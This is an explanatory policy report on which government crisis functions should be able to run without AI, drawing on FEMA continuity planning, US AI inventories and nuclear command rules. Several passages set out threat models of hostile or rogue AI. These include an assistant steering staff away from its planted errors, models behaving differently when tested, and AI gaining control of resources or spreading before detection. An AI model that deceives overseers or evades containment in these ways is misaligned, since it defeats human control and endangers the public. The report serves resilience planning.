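# Which government crisis functions should remain independent of AI systems

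## What it means for a crisis function to be independent of AI

A crisis function is a task that a government must perform during an emergency, such as issuing orders or assessing what has happened. Governments have long planned to continue these tasks after losing a building, a leader or a telephone network. Officials now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, including summarising reports, predicting floods, estimating damage from satellite pictures and drafting documents. Planners therefore also have to prepare for the possibility that, during an emergency, this software will be unavailable, produce wrong results or be controlled by an enemy.

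A crisis function is independent of AI if a government can perform it to a stated standard when AI systems are unavailable, wrong or hostile. A ministry can still use AI for the function every day, as long as it can also perform the function without AI.

### An invented emergency

Suppose a country has a national operations centre, where officials gather reports and pass on decisions around the clock. The centre has an AI assistant that, on ordinary days, merges reports from grid companies, police and hospitals into one summary, screens messages for forgeries and drafts legal notices. At 6.00 one morning attackers break into the control systems of the electricity grid, and two regions lose power. At 7.30 an engineer calls from a substation that the summary lists as working to say it has been without power since 6.00. Nobody in the centre knows whether the assistant missed a report, made one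 up, or is now controlled by the attackers.

The staff still have four functions to perform. Command authority is the power to give binding orders, together with the rules on who holds it when the usual person is missing. In this case, the grid companies want to know whether to cut off a third region to save the rest, and the energy minister is on an aeroplane. Situational awareness means knowing what has happened and what is happening, such as which substations are dark and which hospitals are running on generators. Authentication means confirming that an order is genuine. At 7.40 a caller with the minister's voice tells the centre to disconnect the third region, and somebody must find out whether it is her. Legal decisions are those the law leaves to an accountable official, in this case whether the facts justify declaring an emergency and giving orders to private companies.

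### Absent, wrong or hostile

If the assistant had simply gone down at 6.00, the screens would have gone blank and everyone would have noticed. Staff would have opened a binder of telephone numbers and started calling substations. A centre that has printed the binder and practised using it passes the test of absence, because it can work without the assistant.

The same centre can fail when the assistant is wrong, because nobody has a reason to open the binder. Such errors are more likely in the events a crisis centre exists to handle. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, found that AI excels at standardised, data-heavy tasks in frequent disasters such as floods and wildfires. It found AI not yet well suited to new situations, cases without suitable training data, or moral trade-offs.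 Even a good flood-forecasting system may fail in another river basin with different sensors and hydrology. The academies wrote the review in under six months from existing literature, and newer models may handle more of these cases, but a coordinated attack on a grid would be new to most of the people and systems dealing with it.

Protection against attack needs a separate test from protection against accidental mistakes, because an attacker can choose the errors and steer staff away from them. Suppose a grid has 200 substations and an AI assistant's summary misreports 20 of them. If staff call ten substations picked at random, they have about a two in three chance of finding at least one error. If the assistant picks the ten and an attacker controls the assistant, the attacker can list only substations that were reported correctly, so staff will find no errors.

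A crisis centre that can cope with a hostile AI system may not be able to cope when the system is unavailable. If three analysts compare every line of an AI assistant's summary with the original reports, they will catch false lines, whether planted or accidental. Without the assistant, the same three people face several thousand raw messages, with no summary to check and perhaps no practice in writing one.

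The words "to a stated standard" also matter, because if nobody writes the level down beforehand, any performance will count as a success. The standard can be lower than usual, since nobody expects staff with telephones and a whiteboard to match software that reads every message as it arrives. A fallback is the way staff perform a function when they cannot use or trust its usual tools. Degraded service is the reduced but stated level of performance they accept in the meantime, such as an hourly map that covers only hospitals and water pumps.

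### Four levels of reliance

There are two levels between no AI and total dependence, and most real arrangements probably fall into one of them. The centre's situation summary could be at any of the four levels.

| Level of reliance | Who compiles the summary | What happens when the AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Staff, from calls and written reports | Nothing changes |
| AI as a convenience | Staff, with AI to translate or tidy the text | The work goes more slowly |
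| AI as the main method, with people able to take over in a stated time | The AI, while trained staff stand ready | A gap, then degraded service |
| AI without which the function stops | The AI, and nobody else can | There is no summary |

An agency that uses AI as its main method needs parallel human capacity, meaning trained people, procedures and records kept ready to do the AI's work without it. The time it allows for noticing an AI failure and for people to take over must fit within the function's maximum tolerable downtime. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) uses that term for the longest disruption a function can bear before the damage to the mission becomes unacceptable.

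Suppose the centre can tolerate two hours without a reliable summary, and staff need 45 minutes to take over from the assistant. If the assistant goes down, staff notice at once and the centre recovers in 45 minutes. If the assistant produces false entries and an engineer's call alerts staff 90 minutes after the first one, the takeover brings the total to 135 minutes. The centre then misses its limit, even with the same staff and the same binder. A hostile person controlling the assistant would try to lengthen the 90 minutes. Measuring takeover time from the order to take over therefore leaves out the time before anyone notices the error, which is the part most likely to go badly.

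A function's level of reliance on AI can also rise gradually without anyone deciding on or recording the change, which is called dependency creep. For example, if the staff who once compiled the summary retire and nobody replaces them, AI can go from a convenience to the main method, and then to something the centre cannot work without.

### Why an approving human is not enough

A common safeguard is the human in the loop, a person who must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. In the invented centre, the director approves each disconnection order that the assistant drafts. This usefully stops the software from cutting off a region by itself, but it gives the director no other way to learn which substations have lost power. If the assistant's summary is false, she approves the wrong order in good faith, and if the assistant is down, she has nothing to approve. Automation bias,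 the well-studied tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens her approval further.

A function can also be independent of AI without having a human in the loop. For example, a protective relay on a power line cuts the current when it detects a fault, without AI or a person's approval.

A backup can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces, which engineers call common-cause failure. If an emergency centre buys a second AI assistant from another company, and both assistants read the same falsified grid data, both will list a substation that has lost power as working. Engineers can estimate how often two systems will fail together. A paper binder of phone numbers is also vulnerable in a power cut, because telephones need electricity. FEMA tells agencies to ask a similar question about buildings, which is whether the alternate site's water, power and supply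 chains are isolated enough from the main site's that a single event will not hit both.

### How continuity planners rank functions

Governments can build on existing classifications when deciding what must keep running. A FEMA directive sorts the work of US executive departments and agencies into tiers. Mission essential functions carry out an agency's own mission and cannot be postponed, even in an emergency. FEMA's example is leading the recovery after a disaster. Primary mission essential functions are a smaller set that must run continuously because they support one or more of eight National Essential Functions. Those eight are very broad and include preserving constitutional government, defending the country, responding to attacks at home and protecting the economy.

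To rank its functions, an agency lists them with the statute or order behind each one, picks out those it cannot defer, and gives each a maximum tolerable downtime. An interagency board reviews the candidates for the primary tier, and the National Continuity Coordinator approves them. Agencies must review the lists every two years. The official accountable for each essential function then maps the staff, equipment, data, sites and outside suppliers it needs, and records its output with a measurable standard. One of FEMA's examples is a report that reaches the president within two hours of a disaster, to support a decision on a major disaster declaration. Agencies must also state how far performance can fall before the mission fails. They must resume essential functions within 12 hours of activating their plans and sustain them for 30 days, or until normal operations return.

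The main text of the directive never mentions AI, but much of it applies easily to AI. An AI company is an outside supplier, and FEMA wants agencies to record what each supplier provides and how long they can manage without it. FEMA's telework rules are also a precedent for using a tool without depending on it. Agencies may use telework to keep functions going, but they must still keep a physical site, and FEMA tells them not to make telework their only option because power and communications may fail.

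The method works poorly when a system keeps running but produces false results, because FEMA's five-point scale for the impact of a threat measures interruption. A function that stops for longer than its tolerable downtime scores five, and one that runs without interruption scores one. If an agency applied the scale literally, an assistant that delivered a false summary on schedule would score one. FEMA does mention the corruption of information when it defines high-value computer systems, and agencies may write their own worksheets, so they could easily close this gap, but an agency that copied the standard form would still miss this kind of failure.

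Plans also need people. In February 2026, during a partial government shutdown, FEMA's continuity planning office had furloughed employees and postponed exercises, according to an internal email described in El Nuevo Día's *“Significativamente limitada” la capacidad de FEMA de responder a una emergencia nacional* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security replied that travel necessary for national security could go ahead.

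### How much AI the US government uses

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, collects a yearly inventory of federal AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. That is 105% more than the 1,757 in the first count for 2024. OMB's 2024 list later grew to 2,133 uses, so Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%.

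The total number of reported federal AI uses is a poor measure of reliance on AI. It includes projects that agencies have not yet put into use, as well as retired projects, which make up about 9% of the total. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 as deployed or piloted. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in what the agency was doing (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

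Other gaps also lower the count. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which would handle a large part of any national emergency. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report common commercial products in consolidated form. The inventory also goes out of date quickly. The FBI listed 50 uses in the inventory it published in January 2026, but by August its chief AI officer cited 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

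Agencies label an AI use high-impact, meaning that it carries serious risk, when its output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Brookings counts 445 such uses. It also found 32 uses that had a risk label in 2024 but not in 2025, including software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of these 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the software was not the principal basis for a decision. Even if that is true, software that sorts threats affects which ones an official reads first, and an office that can no longer sort them by hand depends on the software no matter who makes the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether a system is part of the decision-making process at all.

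Agencies must describe testing, impact assessments, monitoring and ways to appeal for high-impact uses of AI. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation. Even complete entries would not show whether an office could do the job without the tool.

### Starting from what a state must be able to do

FEMA's risk formula multiplies likelihood by consequence, so an agency has to estimate how likely a threat is. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that planning for AI crises should not start with likelihood, because expert forecasts differ by orders of magnitude. They cite Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020 and preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. They propose collecting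 varied scenarios, identifying what the government would need to be able to do in each, and favouring the capabilities that recur. Defence planners have worked this way for years. The United States once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, but 12 of them concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards it.

The August 2026 pilot covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. To get a balanced set of scenarios, the team chose three yes-or-no features for each kind, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, raters asked whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response fails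 without it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

The research team itself rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the rankings are illustrative, as the team acknowledges. They judged that 12 of the 13 generally need preparation. Coordination between institutions ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. When they counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright, it fell sharply and containing deployed systems ranked first.

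The procedure is more useful here than the scores. To rate a capability, the team assumes that whatever normally feeds into it is missing. Applying that rule to the operations centre, planners would rate the director's power to command as if the assistant's summary did not exist, which is another form of the test of absence. The pilot does not go that far, since Mengesha and colleagues map what a crisis demands and leave the audit of what a government actually has for later. When judging what could be improvised, they assume a generically competent government, and their criteria do not cover how much of that competence would remain if the failed AI systems were the government's own.

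## Three views of how far governments should rely on AI in a crisis

Once planners know which functions must continue, they have to decide how much of each one AI may do. Most answers fall into three groups. Under the final-decision view, people must make the final decision, and AI may assist with everything before it. Under the AI-free core view, a few functions must be able to run without AI from first information to final order. Under the managed-reliance view, governments should use AI throughout and gain resilience by using several suppliers, testing systems and keeping government control.

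In the hypothetical operations centre, all three camps would accept the AI assistant on an ordinary day but disagree about how to prepare for the attack. Supporters of the final-decision view would let the assistant merge the reports, compare the options and draft the order to disconnect the third region, as long as the director decided whether to issue it. Supporters of an AI-free core would also want staff who could telephone substations, mark up a map and bring the director a recommendation with the assistant switched off. Supporters of managed reliance would spend the money on the AI itself. They might buy a second system from another supplier, test both with falsified grid data, and limit how many customers a single order can cut off.

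Few of the people whose arguments support these views were writing specifically about government in a crisis. Some were writing about city services and others about rogue AI systems, and several made arguments that support more than one view.

### The final-decision view

Supporters of this view start from responsibility.

1. Somebody must answer to courts, parliament and the public for an emergency order, and only a person can do that.
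2. The person who answers for an order is the one whose act gives it force, for example by signing an emergency declaration. That was already so when human staff prepared all the papers.
3. AI can often prepare a decision faster and more accurately than staff can, especially when there is too much data and too little time.
4. Barring AI from preparation would therefore give up speed and accuracy without making anyone more responsible.

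Conclusion: governments should reserve the decisive act for a person and let AI help with everything that leads up to it.

An Australian case shows why the decisive act matters in law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping autonomous systems within legal limits, describes a Full Federal Court ruling about a computer-generated letter. The majority found that the letter recorded no decision, because a decision requires an authorised officer to go through a mental process of reaching a conclusion. If the assistant in the operations centre sent out a disconnection order by itself, a grid company could use the same reasoning to argue that nobody had decided anything.

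The claim about speed and accuracy has support too. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) argues that AI can help where bias, urgency and an excess of data limit what people can do, even if nobody would trust it to decide. Similarly, doctors who do not fully trust AI still use it to screen large numbers of scans and pick out those that a person should review. In disease outbreaks, forecasting models have guided early containment before widespread testing was available. But crisis decisions also involve unreliable information and hard moral choices, which the same work gives as reasons why people find AI difficult to rely on. Supporters of the final-decision view would have AI process the large volume of data and a person make the choice.

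This view is also easy to adopt, because an agency can write the rule into its procedures in an afternoon without hiring anyone or changing its software.

The weakness of this view is that the human reviewer may be able to contribute little. According to the FedScoop commentary *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a reviewer can satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. Supporters can answer that agencies cause these problems by designing the reviewer's job badly, and can fix them. The commentary recommends audit trails, escalation procedures and named officials with the power to suspend a system. But an agency could adopt all of these and still leave its director with no source of facts besides the AI system.

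### The AI-free core view

Suppose the assistant offers the director two options: disconnect the third region, or keep it connected and risk a wider collapse. She weighs them carefully and signs the order to disconnect. She never hears of a third option, to ask the region's largest factories to stop work for two hours. She is fully responsible in law for the order, but the assistant determined much of the outcome by choosing which options to show her. The argument for an AI-free core generalises from cases like this.

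1. Whoever controls the information and options that reach a decision-maker shapes the decision.
2. During an emergency an AI system may be unavailable, wrong or hostile, and officials may not be able to tell which.
3. If the only route from first report to final order passes through AI, a failure anywhere along it can block or distort the order.
4. A state needs a few functions in order to recover everything else, so it cannot wait for somebody to repair an AI system before performing them.

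Conclusion: for those few functions, governments should keep a complete route that does not use AI, with people who have practised using it.

A government that plans to start working by hand once it detects a hostile AI system is relying on methods of detection that were still undeveloped in 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, examined loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. It found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Models may behave differently in tests than in use, and containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The report did not recommend keeping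 any functions free of AI. Its main recommendations were a shared definition of loss of control, incident reporting, escalation protocols with regular exercises, and better containment measures.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, comes closer to the view. He considers only catastrophic incidents, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and asks how to turn the impossible cases into costly ones beforehand. He argues that defenders do not have to outsmart a superintelligent system because they can build on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. This reduces the ways the AI could break in or take over, leaving it with methods that may well fail, such as persuading people. One safeguard he proposes is for all large-scale power generation and distribution to keep a physical shutdown under human control that hacking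 alone could not bypass. Restarting would require two people to authenticate themselves physically.

To contain a rogue AI system, authorities might have to shut down data centres, cloud regions or networks. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order this if they know the harm will be manageable and institutions can go on governing afterwards. A government whose own situation reports and orders ran through those data centres would lose both in the shutdown, and so would have a strong reason to hesitate. Gruetzemacher's paper does not list which government functions to keep free of AI.

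He supports some automation. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he wants circuit breakers that trip automatically, like a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown. His first responses to a hostile AI system include deploying other AI. He sets aside how to detect and verify an incident, assumes that systems secure today would also resist a superintelligent attacker, and says experts would need to refine his examples.

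Experienced officials have asked for similar things in simulations of such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents, programs that act on their own, had carried it out and were spreading worldwide. Many said the country would need secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, and some wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines. They also wanted a much faster way to analyse AI models, possibly through partnerships with AI companies. The exercises show what some officials and analysts would want in a scenario that RAND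 wrote to include a rogue AI, but they do not test whether a manual route would work.

Anyone designing an AI-free route must also decide where it begins. The engineer at the substation may be reading from a screen that AI software updates, and a hospital may have drafted its report with a chatbot. Banning AI only inside the operations centre would let false reports in, but banning it at every earlier step too would exclude most of the information a government receives. Planners would have to name the sources they trust, such as an engineer who has looked at the breaker herself.

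### The managed-reliance view

In January 2025 the US Department of Energy started using software from the company Dataminr to report incidents around its sites, including those of the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department's inventory entry described the AI as working "in place of a large team", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026). The wording suggests that the department would otherwise have had to assemble such a team, which is the situation supporters of managed reliance have in mind.

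1. People working without AI in an emergency are slower, and stress and overload lead them into mistakes of their own.
2. Governments do not have spare staff to duplicate what AI does.
3. A person who overrides a system at the last minute has little time, and often has the same gaps in knowledge that led the agency to buy the system.
4. Designers and testers can work through failures before the emergency, limit what a system is able to do, and arrange for another one to take over.

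Conclusion: governments should use AI throughout their crisis work and put their effort into design, testing, several suppliers and control over the systems.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, supports the claim about human error. Under stress, people misjudge more often, attend to less and tolerate less complexity. The paper also points out that AI may fail when events go beyond the assumptions in its model, so neither people nor AI are enough alone. It recommends changing how work is divided between them to suit the task and the risk, and investing heavily in simulations, exercises and operator experience. These take staff time, which supporters of managed reliance say governments lack.

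Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues against last-minute override in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*. He understands why people want tighter human control when the stakes rise, but thinks they should want better design. He argues that late intervention is often too slow and inconsistent, and suffers from the biases and gaps in information that the system was supposed to correct. He imagines a system that looks for threats in traffic. White vans are so common that one means little by itself, so officers on the ground rely on cues such as odd driving, location and timing. Santoro thinks these judgements need not stay with the officers, because if the cues are regular enough to guide them, designers can build the cues into the system, which will apply them consistently.

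That works for cues somebody has already noticed. During a new kind of attack on a power grid, nobody yet knows which cues matter, and the European science academies found AI poorly suited to new situations. Santoro's examples also involve systems that run as designed but produce biased or crude results, so they give little guidance to an agency whose system is down or under an enemy's control.

Santoro (2026) would still keep a role for people. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* lists safeguards that include thresholds for human review, limits on fully automated decisions where the stakes are high, and rules for when to shut a system down temporarily. If those rules shut down a system during an emergency, people would have to take over its work.

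Jackson (2026), in the RAND perspective *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for planning around failure. He draws on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly connected parts, however good the safety devices. Small failures combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone understands them. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" for the same reason. To limit the damage, he recommends capping how fast AI agents can act, narrowing their permissions, monitoring them for unusual behaviour and keeping a way to halt them.

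Jackson is writing about national competition, so his argument for careful adoption is economic. Accidents will reduce the benefits that countries gain from AI over many years. Suppose AI brings one country benefits worth 100 a year, while accidents cost it 95. Another country adopts AI five years later and keeps its accident costs 5% lower. The early adopter gains 5 a year and the late one 9.75, so the late adopter's total gain overtakes the early adopter's a little over ten years after the early one began. These numbers are invented, as are those behind Jackson's own graphs, and the result depends heavily on them. If accidents cost the early adopter 20 a year instead of 95, catching up would take about four centuries. The argument for careful adoption is therefore much stronger where accidents are expensive, as they would be in crisis work.

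Some of Jackson's advice weighs against heavy reliance on AI. He urges infrastructure operators to preserve ways of restoring service without AI, including manual operation, and accepts that these have real costs. He advises state and local emergency managers to prepare for AI failures that bring down their communications, and expects places that depend fully on AI for coordination to fare much worse than those with a fallback. Supporters of an AI-free core could cite these passages, but they would go further than Jackson. He treats fallbacks as one precaution among many and does not ask for a complete AI-free route from first report to final order.

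Managed reliance also assumes that AI does the work well. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, another RAND report, by Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, still lists as a critical open question whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can effectively support emergency-management tasks. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* nevertheless directs US agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" to AI.

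### Whether governments have reserved any functions from AI

No government appears to have published a list of crisis functions that must be able to run without AI. Several nuclear-armed states have said that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that covers only one kind of decision.

US federal agencies may not contract out functions that the law treats as so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. The first example in the Department of Energy's *Examples of Inherently Governmental Functions*, which draws on the list in the federal procurement rules, is directly conducting criminal investigations. The department calls its list illustrative and notes that a single function may include activities that are not inherently governmental. Since the list concerns contracting, a federal employee who relied on AI for most of an investigation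 would not obviously breach it.

In *Inherently Human Functions*, Rookard, a law professor at Loyola University New Orleans, argues that Congress and the executive branch should create a similar category to keep certain functions away from algorithms, though Rookard concedes that the existing category has frustrated agencies for decades. The new category would focus on functions where an algorithm could do individuals lasting harm that is hard to correct. The people most affected by algorithms would help to define the details, and inspectors general, ombuds offices and private lawsuits would enforce it. That test suits decisions about custody or benefits, but it would probably not cover keeping an accurate map of a failing grid, which involves no decision about an individual. The proposal would also guarantee only that a human decides, not that she has the reliable facts she needs to decide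 properly.

Russia's government is drafting a rule close to the final-decision view, according to the business publication Inc. Russia. The rule would require people to make the final decisions in health care, education, law and public safety, because mistakes there can lead to the loss of life, health or freedom. Experts warned against a complete ban on independent AI decisions. They said software already filters out scans of healthy lungs, and making doctors recheck every one would cancel the benefit. The government is also testing AI for drafting presentations and analysing regulations, which a rule about final decisions would still allow. This account relies on a press report of a draft, which may change.

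A government that wanted a list of crisis functions could start with the essential functions that FEMA already requires US agencies to record. For each one, the agency could note whether its staff can perform it without AI and how long they took the last time they tried.

### Where the views part

The final-decision view depends on officials exercising independent judgement after reading AI-prepared material. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they would. In its experiments, outside expertise changed people's decisions and how confident they felt about them. Tools that gave direct answers, instead of helping people think a problem through, were associated with growing reliance over time. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors.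 An agency could choose tools that help officials think a problem through, so the findings do not rule out using AI to prepare material.

Spatola also found that human experts swayed people more than algorithms did. This is a problem for supporters of an AI-free core, because a minister who reads a briefing from her own staff is not wholly independent either. Supporters can reply that she has several advisers, that she can have them challenge one another, and that an enemy would struggle to corrupt all of them at once. Exercises could help settle the question. An agency could plant false entries in a summary and count how many officials notice them, first with only the summary and then with separate field reports as well.

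Managed reliance needs backups that keep working when the main system fails. Its supporters can point out that a system from another company has different code and staff. But according to Jackson's perspective, many firms' AI tools may run at once in a single data centre. If one tool misbehaves, operators may struggle to tell it apart from the others, and shutting down the whole centre would stop them all. Supporters of an AI-free core see such shared dependencies as a reason to insist on a backup that uses no AI. A manual backup can also share weaknesses with the main system, so both camps have to check their backups.

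The two camps are often estimating the cost of different things. A team large enough to match software that reads every message would be very expensive, and supporters of managed reliance are probably right that no treasury would pay for it. Supporters of an AI-free core need only enough people to keep a few functions running at a reduced level. When money is short, Mengesha and colleagues would favour capabilities that are needed in many scenarios and those that protect cheaply against the worst ones. Staff who can build a picture of events by telephone would be useful in a storm or an ordinary software failure as well as an AI crisis. Whether they are cheap depends on how much practice they need to stay competent, which will differ between drawing a map and running a power grid.

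Unofficial use of AI could undermine all three arrangements. Under a final-decision rule, a tired director might ask a chatbot on her own phone which option to choose, and then sign. In an AI-free core, a clerk might use one to summarise the telephone reports, bringing AI into the core without the planners' knowledge. Under managed reliance, an unapproved tool would escape the testing and the limits on permissions that are meant to make reliance safe. Such habits could contribute to what Gruetzemacher calls slow capture, in which institutions gradually lose control because they depend on AI while people's skills and oversight decay. Official inventories give only a partial warning of this. Brookings notes that the US inventory leaves out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, so it can miss even AI that senior officials supported.

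## Command authority: what a human decision must cover

Nuclear command has the most developed rules on which parts of a crisis decision a person must make. Several governments have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and some US legislators want to write that promise into law. But a nuclear launch takes several steps, and most of these rules cover only one or two of them.

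### From warning to launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. If the country detected a missile attack, events would run roughly as follows.

1. Warning: satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, radars track the missiles, and officers judge whether the attack is real.
2. Conference: military commanders and advisers join the president on a secure call.
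3. Options: the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, describes prepared strike plans with different targets.
4. Decision: the president picks a plan or decides not to launch.
5. Order: the president proves his or her identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends a coded message to the crews.
6. Execution: the crews check the message and launch.

A missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, so the president might have only a few minutes for the fourth step. By then other people and machines have chosen much of the information the president will consider. If the warning is false, or the briefing leaves out the option of waiting, the president can decide freely and still launch for a bad reason.

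AI already does some of the earlier work. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it to interpret large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for limits on weapons, quoted the remark in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball worries that faster operations will weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. It is unclear from the commander's remark which of the six steps use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues for using AI in planning and in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, while keeping human judgement in critical decisions.

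### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, saw the agreement as evidence of a wider consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. But the presidents' wording covers the fourth step, the decision, and does not mention warnings, options or carrying out a launch.

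Britain and France joined the United States in a 2022 statement on human control of launches, according to the defence publication War on the Rocks. Britain and France also have their own broader policy of maintaining human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" could cover the warning and the options, and "executing" could cover the crews. How much the policy restricts AI depends on which actions the two governments consider critical.

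The broadest commitment available is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any parts that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use on their own. The Assembly did not define control or oversight, and its resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

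The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Four of them had already promised human control over launches, so the vote does not mean that they want machines to launch weapons. But they have not accepted the Assembly's broader demand, and only they could carry it out.

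According to University of Pennsylvania researchers (Perry World House, 2026), governments have found it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The researchers still think agreements are worth pursuing now, and they expect an agreement to stay relevant for years because armed forces absorb new technology slowly.

The latest opportunity to address AI came on 19 November 2026, when Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published in full by the People's Daily, does not mention AI, although the dialogue could still cover it.

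Several researchers want governments to be more specific. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su and Chernavskikh (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called for discussion beyond keeping a human in the loop and suggested red lines for how much AI, and what kind, states may build into nuclear and related systems.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed limits on military AI in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Their proposals grew out of a US–China dialogue that has run since 2019. Sisson would let only people start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for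 AI risks*. Jiang would bar AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words for different amounts of automation.

Jiang's other proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could explain that an AI operation was accidental before the other retaliated. When the proposals came out in September 2026, neither government had endorsed them. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, doubts that the existing crisis line works well. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the balloon incident in February 2023, and she argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. A hotline therefore needs somebody at each end with the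 authority to speak.

### American law and the bills of 2026

The United States has one law on AI in nuclear command, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The AGORA archive of AI legislation reproduces the text as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and named three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". Congress attached no penalties or reporting duties.

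The requirement for human action applies after the president has decided. Congress assumed that a president would make the decision and did not address how AI might influence it. In the same section, Congress welcomed careful use of AI to make planning more efficient and to strengthen the security of early-warning and communications networks. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning. But for early warning, Congress mentioned only using AI to secure the networks, not to judge whether their signals show an attack.

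In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, and in it the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons in general.

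The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed on 2 June, would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to select nuclear targets or to carry out a launch or detonation. The ban does not mention the decision to launch. That decision falls under a separate policy statement in the bill, under which AI may not replace accountable human judgement in decisions on the use of force.

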